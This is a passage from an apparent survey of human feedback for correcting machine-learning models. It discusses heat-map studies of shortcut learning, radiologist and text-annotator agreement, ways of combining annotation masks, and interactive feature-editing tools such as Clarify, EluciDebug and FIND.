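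One model was normal. Another had learned a shortcut because the researchers gave each breed its own background in training, with beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow. Others had more obvious faults. The researchers trained one on random labels, reset the final layer of another, and tested a third on breeds that were not in its training data.

People rejected the models with obvious faults, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, depending on the kind of heat map. People who rejected the model with the reset layer rarely gave a wrong heat map as their reason.

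Participants saw the shortcut model classify dogs on the same backgrounds it was trained on, so its answers would usually have been right and gave them little reason for suspicion. A majority said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Median ratings were 2 with two of the heat-map methods and 3 with the third, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model. So people did use the explanations here, but some still recommended the model, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the group as unsure.

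Ratings depended heavily on the heat map method. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the normal one, at an average of 3.05 versus 2.81. With SmoothGrad, the shortcut model averaged 1.98 and the normal one 3.77. In a separate test with birds and dogs, all the methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the planted background, so it isn't obvious why people reacted so differently.

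This experiment had no group that saw only predictions, so it can't show how much the heat maps added. The researchers caution that people may have relied on labels because they could recognise dog breeds. In a field they don't know, people couldn't check the answers and might turn to the explanation or just trust the model.

A well-designed test can separate people who understand the model from people who assume that it is right. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 online participants. One part uses wolves and huskies to test whether explanations help people detect bias. Half of the predictions shown in that part are wrong, so someone who guesses the model's answers from her own knowledge of the animals would guess correctly only half the time.

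### Comparing many mistakes at once

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) replaces heat maps with an interface that shows a person many images from one category, with those the model classified correctly on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The person looks for what the mistakes have in common and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then scores how well each image fits the phrase, and the interface splits the images into those that match and those that don't. It also displays an error score:

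$$\text{error score}=2\,(\text{accuracy}-0.5)$$

Accuracy here measures how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct answers, with both groups counting equally. If "trees" matches 80% of the mistakes and only 20% of the correct answers, the accuracy is 0.8 and the score is 0.6. A phrase that separates them no better than chance scores 0. People can try any number of phrases. The system then uses a phrase to divide the training images of that category in two, and retrains the model's final layer to reduce the loss on whichever part has the higher average loss. The correction therefore applies to a whole category rather than to a single image, as a mask does.

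Lee and colleagues tested the interface with 26 people recruited on Prolific, who had some programming experience but didn't need to know machine learning. Participants worked on two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background of a photograph usually indicates whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model must recognise blond hair, which is correlated with being a woman. Participants took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

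Many participants identified the known shortcuts. For Waterbirds they wrote phrases such as "forest", "trees" and "water", and for CelebA "men" and "short hair". Some also noticed that the model performed poorly on bleached and darker blond hair, which the researchers hadn't known. Other phrases, such as "birds", "eyes" or "smiles", were of little use. Lee and colleagues report that some people gave feedback that was too general or just described the category, and that some found only very conspicuous errors.

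The main outcome was worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of images it classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Both categories weighted equally | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
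| With non-experts' phrases, mean | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| With the best non-expert's phrase | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| With a researcher's phrase | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| With the shortcut labelled on the training images (Group DRO) | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

On CelebA, a few minutes of work by a non-expert brought most of the benefit of labelling the shortcut image by image. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by a mean of only 6.4 points over ordinary training, and average accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Both means use each person's best phrase, picked afterwards by the accuracy it produced, so a developer who had to choose a phrase beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

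Unlike a heat map of a single image, the interface let people see that the mistakes had something in common, compare them with correct answers, and check a guess against the data immediately. The prompt also made it clear that the model had a consistent fault, so these people were closer to the warned group in the 2022 study than to the unwarned one. No one has tested both kinds of display on the same people with the same shortcut, and the outcomes also differ (a rating in one case, a retrained model in the other), so the better result can't be credited to the interface alone.

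The approach also needs labelled images on which the shortcut fails. If every pre-puberty X-ray in the engineer's hospital carries the tag, and no other X-ray does, the model will make no tag-related mistakes there, and the side of the screen showing its mistakes will contain nothing useful. A heat map of a tagged X-ray could then reveal more. The person must also be able to put the fault into words, and CLIP must be able to match those words to images, which Lee and colleagues consider doubtful for specialised areas such as medical imaging.

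Grouping evidence across many examples may work for explanations too. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations of many audio clips, and pass them to people to audit. Their method revealed, for example, a model that used laughter to predict applause. A listener who heard one clip might reasonably think the laughter was a coincidence. The results concern the method, not how reliably human auditors would object to the laughter.

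### Whether experts do better

Clarify compares experts with lay people on a small scale. The researchers' own phrases did better than the average non-expert's on both datasets, by about 6 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA, but the best non-expert beat them on Waterbirds. The researchers knew their interface and the usual shortcuts in these datasets, so one might have expected a larger gap. They also used Clarify on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found 31 groups of images on which a model did badly. For example, it failed to recognise sliding doors when they were on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. No lay users attempted this task, so it shows only what people who know the method can find.

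*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) compares how well human-resources employees and job seekers, who differ in their knowledge of the subject, could find a bias using a fairness-assessment tool. Most participants found it, but 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and another 14 were wrong. Age had a modest effect on success, but participants' other characteristics did not predict it, and neither did their understanding scores. Time spent on the task was the best predictor, although this may partly reflect motivation, since people who care more about the answer would take longer and look harder.

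The study also found that people could point to the worst-treated group without understanding why the system treated it worse. That may be enough to report a problem, but a person who has to mark the feature responsible needs to know which one it is.

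## Experts and lay annotators marking different evidence for the same case

Two people can notice the same fault in a model and still mark different parts of the input. Training the model on one person's markings may then penalize it for using features that the other person regards as evidence. The problem is more serious if people who agree on an answer often disagree about the reason for it. Much of the data on how often this happens comes from datasets that researchers built for another purpose, usually to check whether models' explanations resemble people's.

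### Radiologists outlining the same finding

CheXlocalize (Saporta et al., 2022) contains chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Its test images have two independent sets of outlines. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines, and three others with 9, 10 and 18 years drew the second set under the same instructions. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), the reference pair outlined only findings that the dataset already listed as present, so they only had to decide where each finding was.

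The second group also marked the most representative point of each finding. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports how often that point fell inside the reference outline. It also reports this rate for the brightest point of a neural network's heat map and for a cell picked at random from an eight-by-eight grid over the image. The three right-hand columns show percentages.

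| Finding | X-rays | Radiologists | Network | Random cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 10 | 100.0 | 39.2 | 7.5 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 175 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 16.0 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 177 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 9.5 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 120 | 71.8 | 50.7 | 8.6 |
| Airspace opacity (hazy area in the lung) | 309 | 55.9 | 49.8 | 8.6 |
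| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 35 | 51.0 | 73.8 | 10.4 |

Averaged over nine findings, the radiologists scored 80.1%, the network 59.9% and random cells 11.9%. So experts usually pointed to the same place, but only about half the time on hazy findings without a clear edge.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) gives a higher figure for the same radiologists, 88.8% of 520 findings. This figure excludes airspace opacity and counts every marked finding equally, so common findings with good agreement weigh more.

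Radiologists agree less about how far a finding extends. Qiu compared the two sets of outlines on the 1,294 pairs of image and finding that both groups had marked. The second group's outline was usually the smaller one, with a median of 68.2% of the reference area, and it was the larger one in only 14.7% of pairs. This limits how well the outlines can match. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the total area that either outline covers, and for any two regions

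$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\;\le\;\frac{\text{smaller area}}{\text{larger area}}$$

In at least half of the pairs, the overlap can't have exceeded 0.682, even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one. Qiu's paper is a single-author preprint, but this measurement only requires counting pixels.

For atelectasis the overlap was much lower. *CheXseg* (2021) describes a model trained on both expert outlines and heat maps, whose overlap with the reference was 2.56 times the radiologists' own. Overlap can't exceed 1, so the radiologists' average was at most about 0.39. Yet in CheXlocalize, radiologists' points landed inside the reference outline 87% of the time. If the two results describe similar readers, the experts agreed about where the collapsed tissue was but drew very different borders around it. Part of the gap may also come from findings that one group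 did not mark at all, because the measure used with CheXlocalize, as defined in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), includes missed findings in the average.

Experts draw almost identical regions when the anatomy has a clear edge. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (2021), pairs of radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs with an average overlap of 0.92, even though they held no discussion between the two trial rounds to improve agreement.

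High agreement on the heart is partly due to its position, which is always roughly the same. On ChestX-ray14, another X-ray collection, Qiu found that a box in a fixed position met his loosest overlap criterion on every X-ray with an enlarged heart. He therefore compared each box with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere. The second group's boxes beat these controls on seven of eight findings. When he swapped the groups, using the same marks but treating the second group's as correct and the reference outlines as the prediction, the boxes beat the controls on only four of eight.

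Eye-tracking gives similar evidence. The 2021 study *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* recorded where radiologists looked on 91 X-rays. Each radiologist's gaze map resembled the average of the others' much more closely than a GradCAM map did. But after a correction for the tendency to look at the middle of the picture, the similarity between radiologists fell to 0.028, barely above zero. Looking at a region is not the same as marking it as evidence, so this result is weaker evidence about corrections than the outlines are.

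### When a model and an expert mark different places

A developer might treat the distance between a model's heat map and an expert's outline as a measure of how wrong the model's reason is. On most findings, the model's map matches the reference less well than a second group of experts does. Chapagai and colleagues found that the heat map's peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of the 520 findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

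Consolidation is an exception in Gosai and colleagues' comparison, because the network matched the reference more often than the second group of radiologists did (73.8% against 51.0%). The result is based on only 35 X-rays, so the gap could narrow in a larger sample, but it is hard to call the radiologists wrong whenever they differ from the reference. If the second group had reviewed the network's heat maps, they might have "corrected" some that the reference radiologists would have accepted.

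A model's choice can also miss the correct location and still be anatomically plausible. Gosai and colleagues asked two general-purpose models and one medical model to pick the grid cell where a named finding was most prominent. GPT-5, one of the general-purpose models, picked a correct cell 49.7% of the time. A radiologist who reviewed the misses judged that only 6.3% of its choices, averaged over the findings, were in anatomically implausible places for the condition. Most of the remaining misses partly overlapped the outline or fell in a region where the finding could have been.

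A heat map can highlight a plausible part of the body even when the model's answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly heat maps concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this separated a model's correct positive findings from its false ones. On X-rays from the hospital where the convolutional network had trained, it did no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. At a Vietnamese site, concentration on the chest was associated with correct answers (0.618), but confidence still did better. The researchers attribute much of the change to a different mix of findings. They did not measure whether the heat maps highlighted the lesion, and no radiologist read the maps. Still, an expert who approves explanations because they highlight a reasonable part of the body will approve many that accompany wrong answers.

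### Three readers of one sentence

The disagreement is easier to examine in text, because one can count the words. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all label this ten-word review as negative: "This film has truly dreadful dialogue and a clumsy ending." Ana marks "has truly dreadful" as her evidence, Ben marks "truly dreadful dialogue", and Carla marks "dreadful" and "clumsy".

Ana and Ben share two of the four words that either of them marked, so their overlap is 0.5. Ana and Carla share one word out of four, as do Ben and Carla, so the overlap for each of those pairs is 0.25. All three agree on the label, but their average overlap on the evidence is only 0.33.

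*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for an answer. It uses the same measure, and counts a model's marked passage as a match if its overlap with a person's passage is above 0.5. By that rule, none of our three readers matches any other, so a model that marked exactly what Ana marked would fail against Ben's marks.

### Agreement on labels and agreement on words

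*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for two datasets of abusive language, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Labels | Agreement on labels | Agreement on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English) | 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab | 3 | normal, offensive, hate speech | 0.42 | 0.49 |
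| HateBRXplain (Portuguese) | 7,000 Instagram comments about politicians | 2 experts | offensive, not offensive | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The two experts on the Portuguese comments agreed well about whether a comment was offensive and less well about which words made it so. The annotators of the English posts in HateXplain agreed poorly about both. There is no sign that they disagreed more about the words than about the label, perhaps because an offensive post often contains one obvious slur and the harder decision is whether the post amounts to hate speech. The datasets also differ in language and number of labels, so comparing them can't show whether expertise made the difference. The overall agreement coefficients for labels and words also don't show whether the people who chose different labels were the same ones who marked different words.

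DeYoung and colleagues describe agreement on the marked evidence as substantial or better in all six ERASER datasets for which they measured it.

| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | check a claim against a source text | 0.85 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 0.74 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | answer questions about a passage | 0.73 | 99 |
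| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 0.71 | 96 |
| CoS-E | choose the commonsense answer | 0.62 | 100 |
| BoolQ | answer yes or no from a Wikipedia article | 0.62 | 199 |

Agreement between annotators is probably lower than these numbers suggest. For Movie Reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. In the example above, the majority marks "truly dreadful". From the same marks, kappa averages 0.32 between pairs of readers but 0.62 between each reader and the majority.

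In Movie Reviews only two people marked each text, so a majority presumably required both. Each person's marks would then automatically contain the whole majority passage, which fits the reported finding that individuals marked 98.9% of its words. The reverse figure is more informative, since only 69.3% of the words a person marked were in the majority passage. If both people marked about the same number of words, then roughly 53% of the words marked by either person were marked by both, even though the kappa is 0.71. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked some texts themselves and compared the result with the existing marks. This avoids comparing people with a majority that includes their own marks, but it measures how well researchers who know the task can reproduce the marks.

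Doctors marked the evidence in one of the seven datasets, which covers the results of medical trials. DeYoung and colleagues expected the doctors to agree closely but couldn't check, because they collected only one complete set of marks per text.

### Why people mark different evidence

Ana and Ben disagree about where a phrase begins and ends, much as two radiologists might draw a wide and a narrow border around the same patch of collapsed lung. How often this happens depends partly on the unit that people mark. Most of the ERASER datasets use whole sentences, so annotators cannot disagree about boundaries within a sentence. A developer who wanted higher agreement could therefore use larger units, but a mask of whole sentences would let the model rely on any word inside them.

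Carla's marks differ from the other two for a better reason. "Dreadful" and "clumsy" are separate pieces of evidence, and either would justify the label alone. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish evidence that is sufficient for a judgment from evidence that is comprehensive, meaning that it includes everything that supports the judgment. For a model, they turn this into two measurements:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

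$m$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted category, $x$ is the whole text, $r$ is the marked part, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without it. A small first number means the marked words are enough, and a large second number means little evidence remains without them.

The same test works informally on people's annotations. Ana's marks, "has truly dreadful", are sufficient because they are enough to identify a negative review. They are not comprehensive, because deleting them still leaves "a clumsy ending". Carla's two words are comprehensive, because deleting them leaves no criticism. All three readers are right, but Carla answered a broader question.

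What annotators mark depends on their instructions. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), CoS-E's annotators saw the correct answer and highlighted the words in the question that justified it, while e-SNLI's highlighted words they considered important. DeYoung and colleagues add that e-SNLI's annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the second contradicted the first, and could mark words only in the second if it was neutral. Such rules may raise agreement by leaving people fewer choices. The original marks in Movie Reviews were not necessarily comprehensive, so the researchers paid new annotators to mark all the evidence in part of the dataset.

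Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes. In CheXlocalize, the reference group alone outlined 37 findings, and the second group alone outlined 3. The second group may have missed some of the 37, although a radiologist may also have looked and not thought the finding was there.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) provides evidence of errors in text annotation. Its model disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels (56%) to be problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language aimed at a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. The reviewers could have been inclined to side with their own model. They also did not review posts where the model agreed with the label,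 so the figure excludes any mistakes the model shared with the annotators.

The reviewers also found that annotators had distinguished "offensive" posts from "hate speech" inconsistently. The annotators may have been careless, but it could equally be that some posts are borderline and thoughtful people will keep disagreeing about them, no matter how careful their marking is.

One way to separate loose instructions from real ambiguity is to clarify the instructions and ask again. *X-MuTeST* (2026) presents a multilingual hate speech dataset in which three people marked the words in each text. Agreement was moderate to substantial in the early rounds and rose after further guidance sessions and a second round of marking. The disagreement that disappeared was probably due to unclear rules or slips. But guidance sessions can also teach people to follow a convention, which raises agreement without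 making the marks more accurate. A developer who wants to know what users would object to may therefore prefer the untrained answers.

Researchers can also ask annotators how sure they are. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and colleagues (2023) had annotators label features of birds in photographs, such as colour, by giving each option up to 100 points of probability. Many gave more than 100 points in total across a group of related features. The researchers attribute this partly to birds with more than one colour and partly to overconfidence. Someone who gives 80 points to grey and 70 to brown may be describing a bird that is both, or may be too sure of two guesses. Confidence ratings help to find doubtful cases, but a developer needs a follow-up question, such as whether both colours can be present at once, to learn which kind of doubt it is.

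### Turning several masks into one

Most training methods need a single mask per example. For the film review, there are three simple ways to combine the marks:

| Rule | Words the model may use | Words it must ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Union (anyone marked it) | has, truly, dreadful, dialogue, clumsy | 5 |
| Majority (at least two marked it) | truly, dreadful | 8 |
| Intersection (everyone marked it) | dreadful | 9 |

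If the developer applies Ross and colleagues' penalty to the ignored words, the union teaches the model that "clumsy" counts but also lets it use "dialogue". That word is not evidence of quality, and it could become a shortcut if bad reviews in the training data mention dialogue more often. The majority removes "dialogue" but also penalizes the model for using "clumsy", which is sound evidence. The intersection teaches the model to rely on "dreadful" alone. This is the least noisy signal, but reviews that call a film clumsy and nothing worse would be harder to classify.

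Union and intersection have the reverse effects when people mark what the model should ignore, as they do in most correction methods. The union of three "ignore" masks forbids the most evidence, and the intersection the least. A developer who doesn't want to penalize good evidence would therefore take the union of masks that show what to use, or the intersection of masks that show what to ignore. But then one person who accepts snow as a sign of wolves can keep that shortcut in the model.

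The number of annotators also matters, because each new person can only enlarge a union and only shrink an intersection. One careless annotator who marks every word makes the union useless, and one who marks nothing empties the intersection. A majority vote among three people still works if one of them is careless. For X-rays, the choice of rule can change the mask a lot. In at least half of the pairs Qiu compared, the intersection of the two outlines covers at most 68% of their union.

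A soft mask avoids the choice by recording the share of people who marked each word. "Dreadful" gets 1, "truly" gets 0.67, and "has", "dialogue" and "clumsy" get 0.33 each. The model is not penalized for using "dreadful", and it is penalized less for using "clumsy" than for using a word nobody marked.

Muscato and colleagues tested these options by training models to pay attention to the words people had marked. The table shows results, in percentages, for one of their methods, which trains the model on labels and marked words together. "Match" is a score for how often the words the model relied on overlapped sufficiently with the marked ones.

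| Mask used in training | HateXplain, accuracy | HateXplain, match | HateBRXplain, accuracy | HateBRXplain, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 69.6 | 53.9 | 90.4 | 71.6 |
| Union | 67.4 | 48.4 | 89.7 | 32.1 |
| Randomly sampled words | 65.9 | 55.7 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Soft (with soft labels) | 68.4 | 53.0 | 90.9 | 42.9 |

They conclude that softer masks and labels generally work better, but these results support a weaker claim. On the Portuguese comments, random words gave the same accuracy as the majority's words, and the gaps between the rules were about a point. The gaps on the English posts reached 3.7 points, but each model had only one random seed, so it's unclear how much of this is noise. The majority mask's large lead on the Portuguese match score may come partly from how the match was measured. If the reference words are also the majority's, a model trained on those words has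 an advantage.

On the English posts, training with soft masks and soft labels scored 69.4% on a measure that gives credit for predicting how the annotators' votes split, compared with 64.4% for majority masks. But union masks with ordinary labels reached 69.2%, and random words 67.6%, so recording people's disagreement exactly can't explain most of the gain. On the Portuguese comments, all four scores were between 87.6% and 88.0%.

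In some datasets, annotators settle disagreements before the marks are released. In *VinDr-CXR*, a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays, three radiologists independently marked each of the 15,000 training scans, and five reached a consensus on each of the 3,000 test scans. Each released box in ChestX-ray14 comes from one radiologist, who had already seen the name of the finding. With a single set of marks, whether from a consensus or from one person, a developer cannot tell which borders are debatable. Keeping each person's marks separate preserves that information and lets the developer change the rule for combining them later.

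Counting votes can't distinguish Carla's "clumsy" from a slip of the mouse, because each has one vote out of three. A majority vote is a sensible filter if most disagreements in a dataset are slips. But if most come from people choosing different but sufficient evidence, it deletes good reasons, and fewer would be lost by asking annotators to mark all the evidence or by taking the union of their marks. To find out which is the case, a developer can sample the words that only one person marked and ask the other annotators whether they would accept them.

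## Users choosing which words a sentiment classifier may use

Removing a word that people agree is irrelevant can make a model worse. Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example from product reviews, where the word "problems" predicts a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who saw "problems" listed as evidence of a positive review would be tempted to remove it, and the classifier would lose a useful feature.

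Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied what happens when someone makes dozens of such choices in a row. They call a choice local if the person makes it without considering all the available information, and suspected that choices that each look sensible can together make the model worse.

### Keep or remove

The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The interface showed one word at a time, with ten snippets of reviews that contained it and scores for how well the model would do with and without it. Users marked each word as relevant or not. They couldn't add words or change weights. Removing a word affected every review, unlike a mask on a single text.

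The 25 participants were students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves. Each worked with a separate random sample of 400 labelled reviews for training the model and 100 development reviews for checking it after each change. The classifier was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. It started with about 6,460 words and short phrases, and users judged the 56 words most informative about the label. The program retrained the model after each removal, so every new score reflected the earlier choices.

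The scores were F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of positive reviews that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews not used in the session. So over about 17 minutes, people saw the model appear to improve while its performance on new reviews stayed the same or got slightly worse.

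Wu and colleagues report that the loss is not statistically significant (p = 0.230) and that its confidence interval includes zero. But their reported mean change of −0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people, would normally give an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. One of the numbers may be a misprint. Either way, there is no sign of a gain.

Some participants ended up with a better model, but the researchers found nothing that set them apart, such as the order of the words or the number they kept. Even these participants' scores rose and fell along the way.

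### What people based their choices on

In a separate study, Wu and colleagues gave 100 crowd workers the same interface with invented scores, so that they could set the scores against the meaning of the words. For "amazing", the display claimed that the imaginary model would score 52 with the word and 94 without it. The researchers then estimated how the two kinds of evidence affected the odds that a worker would call a word relevant:

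$$\log\frac{P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{not relevant})}=-1.301+1.061\,\Delta S+3.464\,T-0.621\,\Delta S\,T$$

$\Delta S$ is how much the score favors keeping the word, and $T$ is the strength of the word's positive or negative tone according to a dictionary, both on comparable scales. Tone had about three times the weight of the score. The weights for the 25 practitioners were almost the same (3.270 for tone and 1.099 for the score), so training in machine learning didn't make people rely more on measured performance. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of tone at 4.24 and the score at 1.96.

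Their choices support this. On average, practitioners removed 28.3 of the 56 words. According to the score, 25.8 words were better removed, and the practitioners' removals included 14.2 of them. Removing 28.3 words at random would have matched about 13 (28.3 × 25.8 / 56).

They may have been right to distrust the score. It typically moved by four or five points when the program removed one word, which is a lot for one feature among thousands. With only 100 development reviews, a few reviews being classified differently can move the score that much, and random forests also vary a little each time they are trained. But if people mostly ignored the score, it is hard to explain how they overfitted to it, so the rise on the development reviews is only partly explained.

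### Bad judgement or overfitting

A user can go wrong by trusting mistaken ideas about words. A user can also go wrong by overfitting, which here means choosing changes that suit the development examples and don't carry over to new texts. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues simulated users who followed one of three rules:

- The tone rule prefers words with a strong tone and ignores the score, so it can't overfit by chasing the score.
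- The score rule accepts a change only if F1 on the development set rises, so it can't go wrong through false beliefs about words.
- The mixed rule weighs both, in the proportions estimated from the practitioners.

The researchers tested each rule on film reviews, tweets and e-mails (classified as spam or genuine), with three learning algorithms and three ways of editing. The simulated user could delete words, replace a word with phrases that contain it, or work through misclassified texts and fix each one. A run ended only after 1,000 rejected changes in a row, so users giving up too early could not explain the outcome. There were 97,200 runs in total.

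None of the rules had a detectable average effect on test F1 (p = 0.118 for tone, 0.345 for score and 0.144 for the mixture). This suggests that neither mistaken beliefs nor overfitting fully explains the failure, because it persists when the simulation removes either one.

However, the simulations don't rule out that good judgement about words could help. The tone rule relied on a dictionary that scores words out of context, so it rated "Oscar" as neutral, although the word is high praise in a film review. No simulated user knew which words were truly predictive. Raghavan, Madani and Jones tested an ideal user with this knowledge in *InterActive Feature Selection* and found that reweighting words could improve text classifiers considerably, beyond what active learning achieved alone. Wu and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary users' choices helped less than an ideal user's. The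 quality of the choices therefore matters, at least when labelled texts are scarce.

The amount of data made the clearest difference. The totals in the table include both training and development texts.

| Labelled texts | Average effect of editing on test F1 | Standard deviation of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | gain (p < 0.001) | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | none detected (p = 0.359) | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | loss (p < 0.001) | 0.009 |

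The effects were small throughout. Dataset size affected the final F1 far more than the editing did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that people's time may be better spent labelling more texts.

The simulation results also differ from the experiment's in one respect. Simulated users gained slightly on film reviews and gained overall with 500 texts, but the real practitioners, who had 500 labelled film reviews, gained nothing.

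### Hockey, baseball and ten labelled messages

The most encouraging evidence for word-level corrections comes from EluciDebug, the program that let users raise or lower a word's weight. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested it with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The program sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about hockey or baseball. It started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unsorted ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

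Forty people used the full program, which showed the words and folder sizes behind each prediction. They could label messages, add or remove words, drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards either sport, and undo mistakes. After each change, arrows marked confidence levels that had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked predictions that had flipped. The other 37 people used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

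EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages of a given category and multiplies these probabilities together. The probability of word $w$ in category $c$ is

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{p_{wc}+F_{wc}}{\sum_v p_{vc}+\sum_v F_{vc}}$$

where $F_{wc}$ counts how often the word occurs in the labelled messages of that category, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The term $p_{wc}$ is normally 1, which stops an unseen word from having a probability of zero. It works like an imaginary extra occurrence, and dragging a bar upwards increases it.

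Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 30 times in total in the labelled messages on each sport. "Stanley" (from the Stanley Cup, a hockey trophy) occurs twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. Its probability is 3/40 for hockey and 1/40 for baseball, so the word favours hockey by a factor of 3. If a user drags the hockey bar until $p$ is 9, the hockey probability becomes 11/48 and the factor rises to about 9, a change that would otherwise take several labelled messages.

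| Average per person | Words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages opened | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Only the first F1 comparison favours EluciDebug. For the people who only labelled, the short list contained the ten words that the program ranked as most informative. The others had chosen their own list, adding an average of 34.5 words and removing 8.2. When Kulesza and colleagues later gave both groups' classifiers the full vocabulary, those of the people who had only labelled scored higher. This fits the advice to label more, since these people had labelled almost four times as many messages in the same half hour.

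However, F1 rose by 0.34 points per action in the full version, counting both labels and changes to words, compared with 0.16 points in the version with labels only. After equal numbers of actions, the people who only labelled never had the better classifier, even with the full vocabulary. This matters if labelled messages are expensive or hard to find, but less so when a label takes a few seconds.

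Kulesza and colleagues found no difference in reported workload with the full version, which people rated as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6). Those who used it scored 52% higher on understanding the classifier, mostly because they recognised that it relied on words with no obvious link to the topic. They scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size. But their test materials included a display of the important words, like the one in the program, so some of their advantage may have come from reading the answers off the page.

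Wu and colleagues criticise EluciDebug for having no development set, so users could overfit to the test messages without warning. Kulesza and colleagues don't describe a set of messages hidden from participants, so the final scores may be somewhat too high. This is not much of a problem for someone who just wants to sort her own messages, because the messages in view are the ones she cares about.

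### Switching off hidden features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked crowd workers to judge what a neural network had learned as a whole. Their text classifiers had 30 hidden features, each of which responds to certain short phrases. For every feature, the system drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the category it suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority didn't choose the category that the model used the feature for, the system switched the feature off:

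$$\mathbf p=\mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf W\odot\mathbf Q)\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b\big)$$

Here $\mathbf f$ holds the values of the 30 features for a text, $\mathbf W$ holds the weight of each feature for each category, and $\mathbf b$ holds a constant for each category. $\mathbf Q$ is a table of ones, with a column of zeros for each feature that people rejected. Multiplying $\mathbf W$ and $\mathbf Q$ entry by entry ($\odot$) sets the rejected weights to zero, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The system then retrains only the remaining weights and the constants of this final step on the original data.

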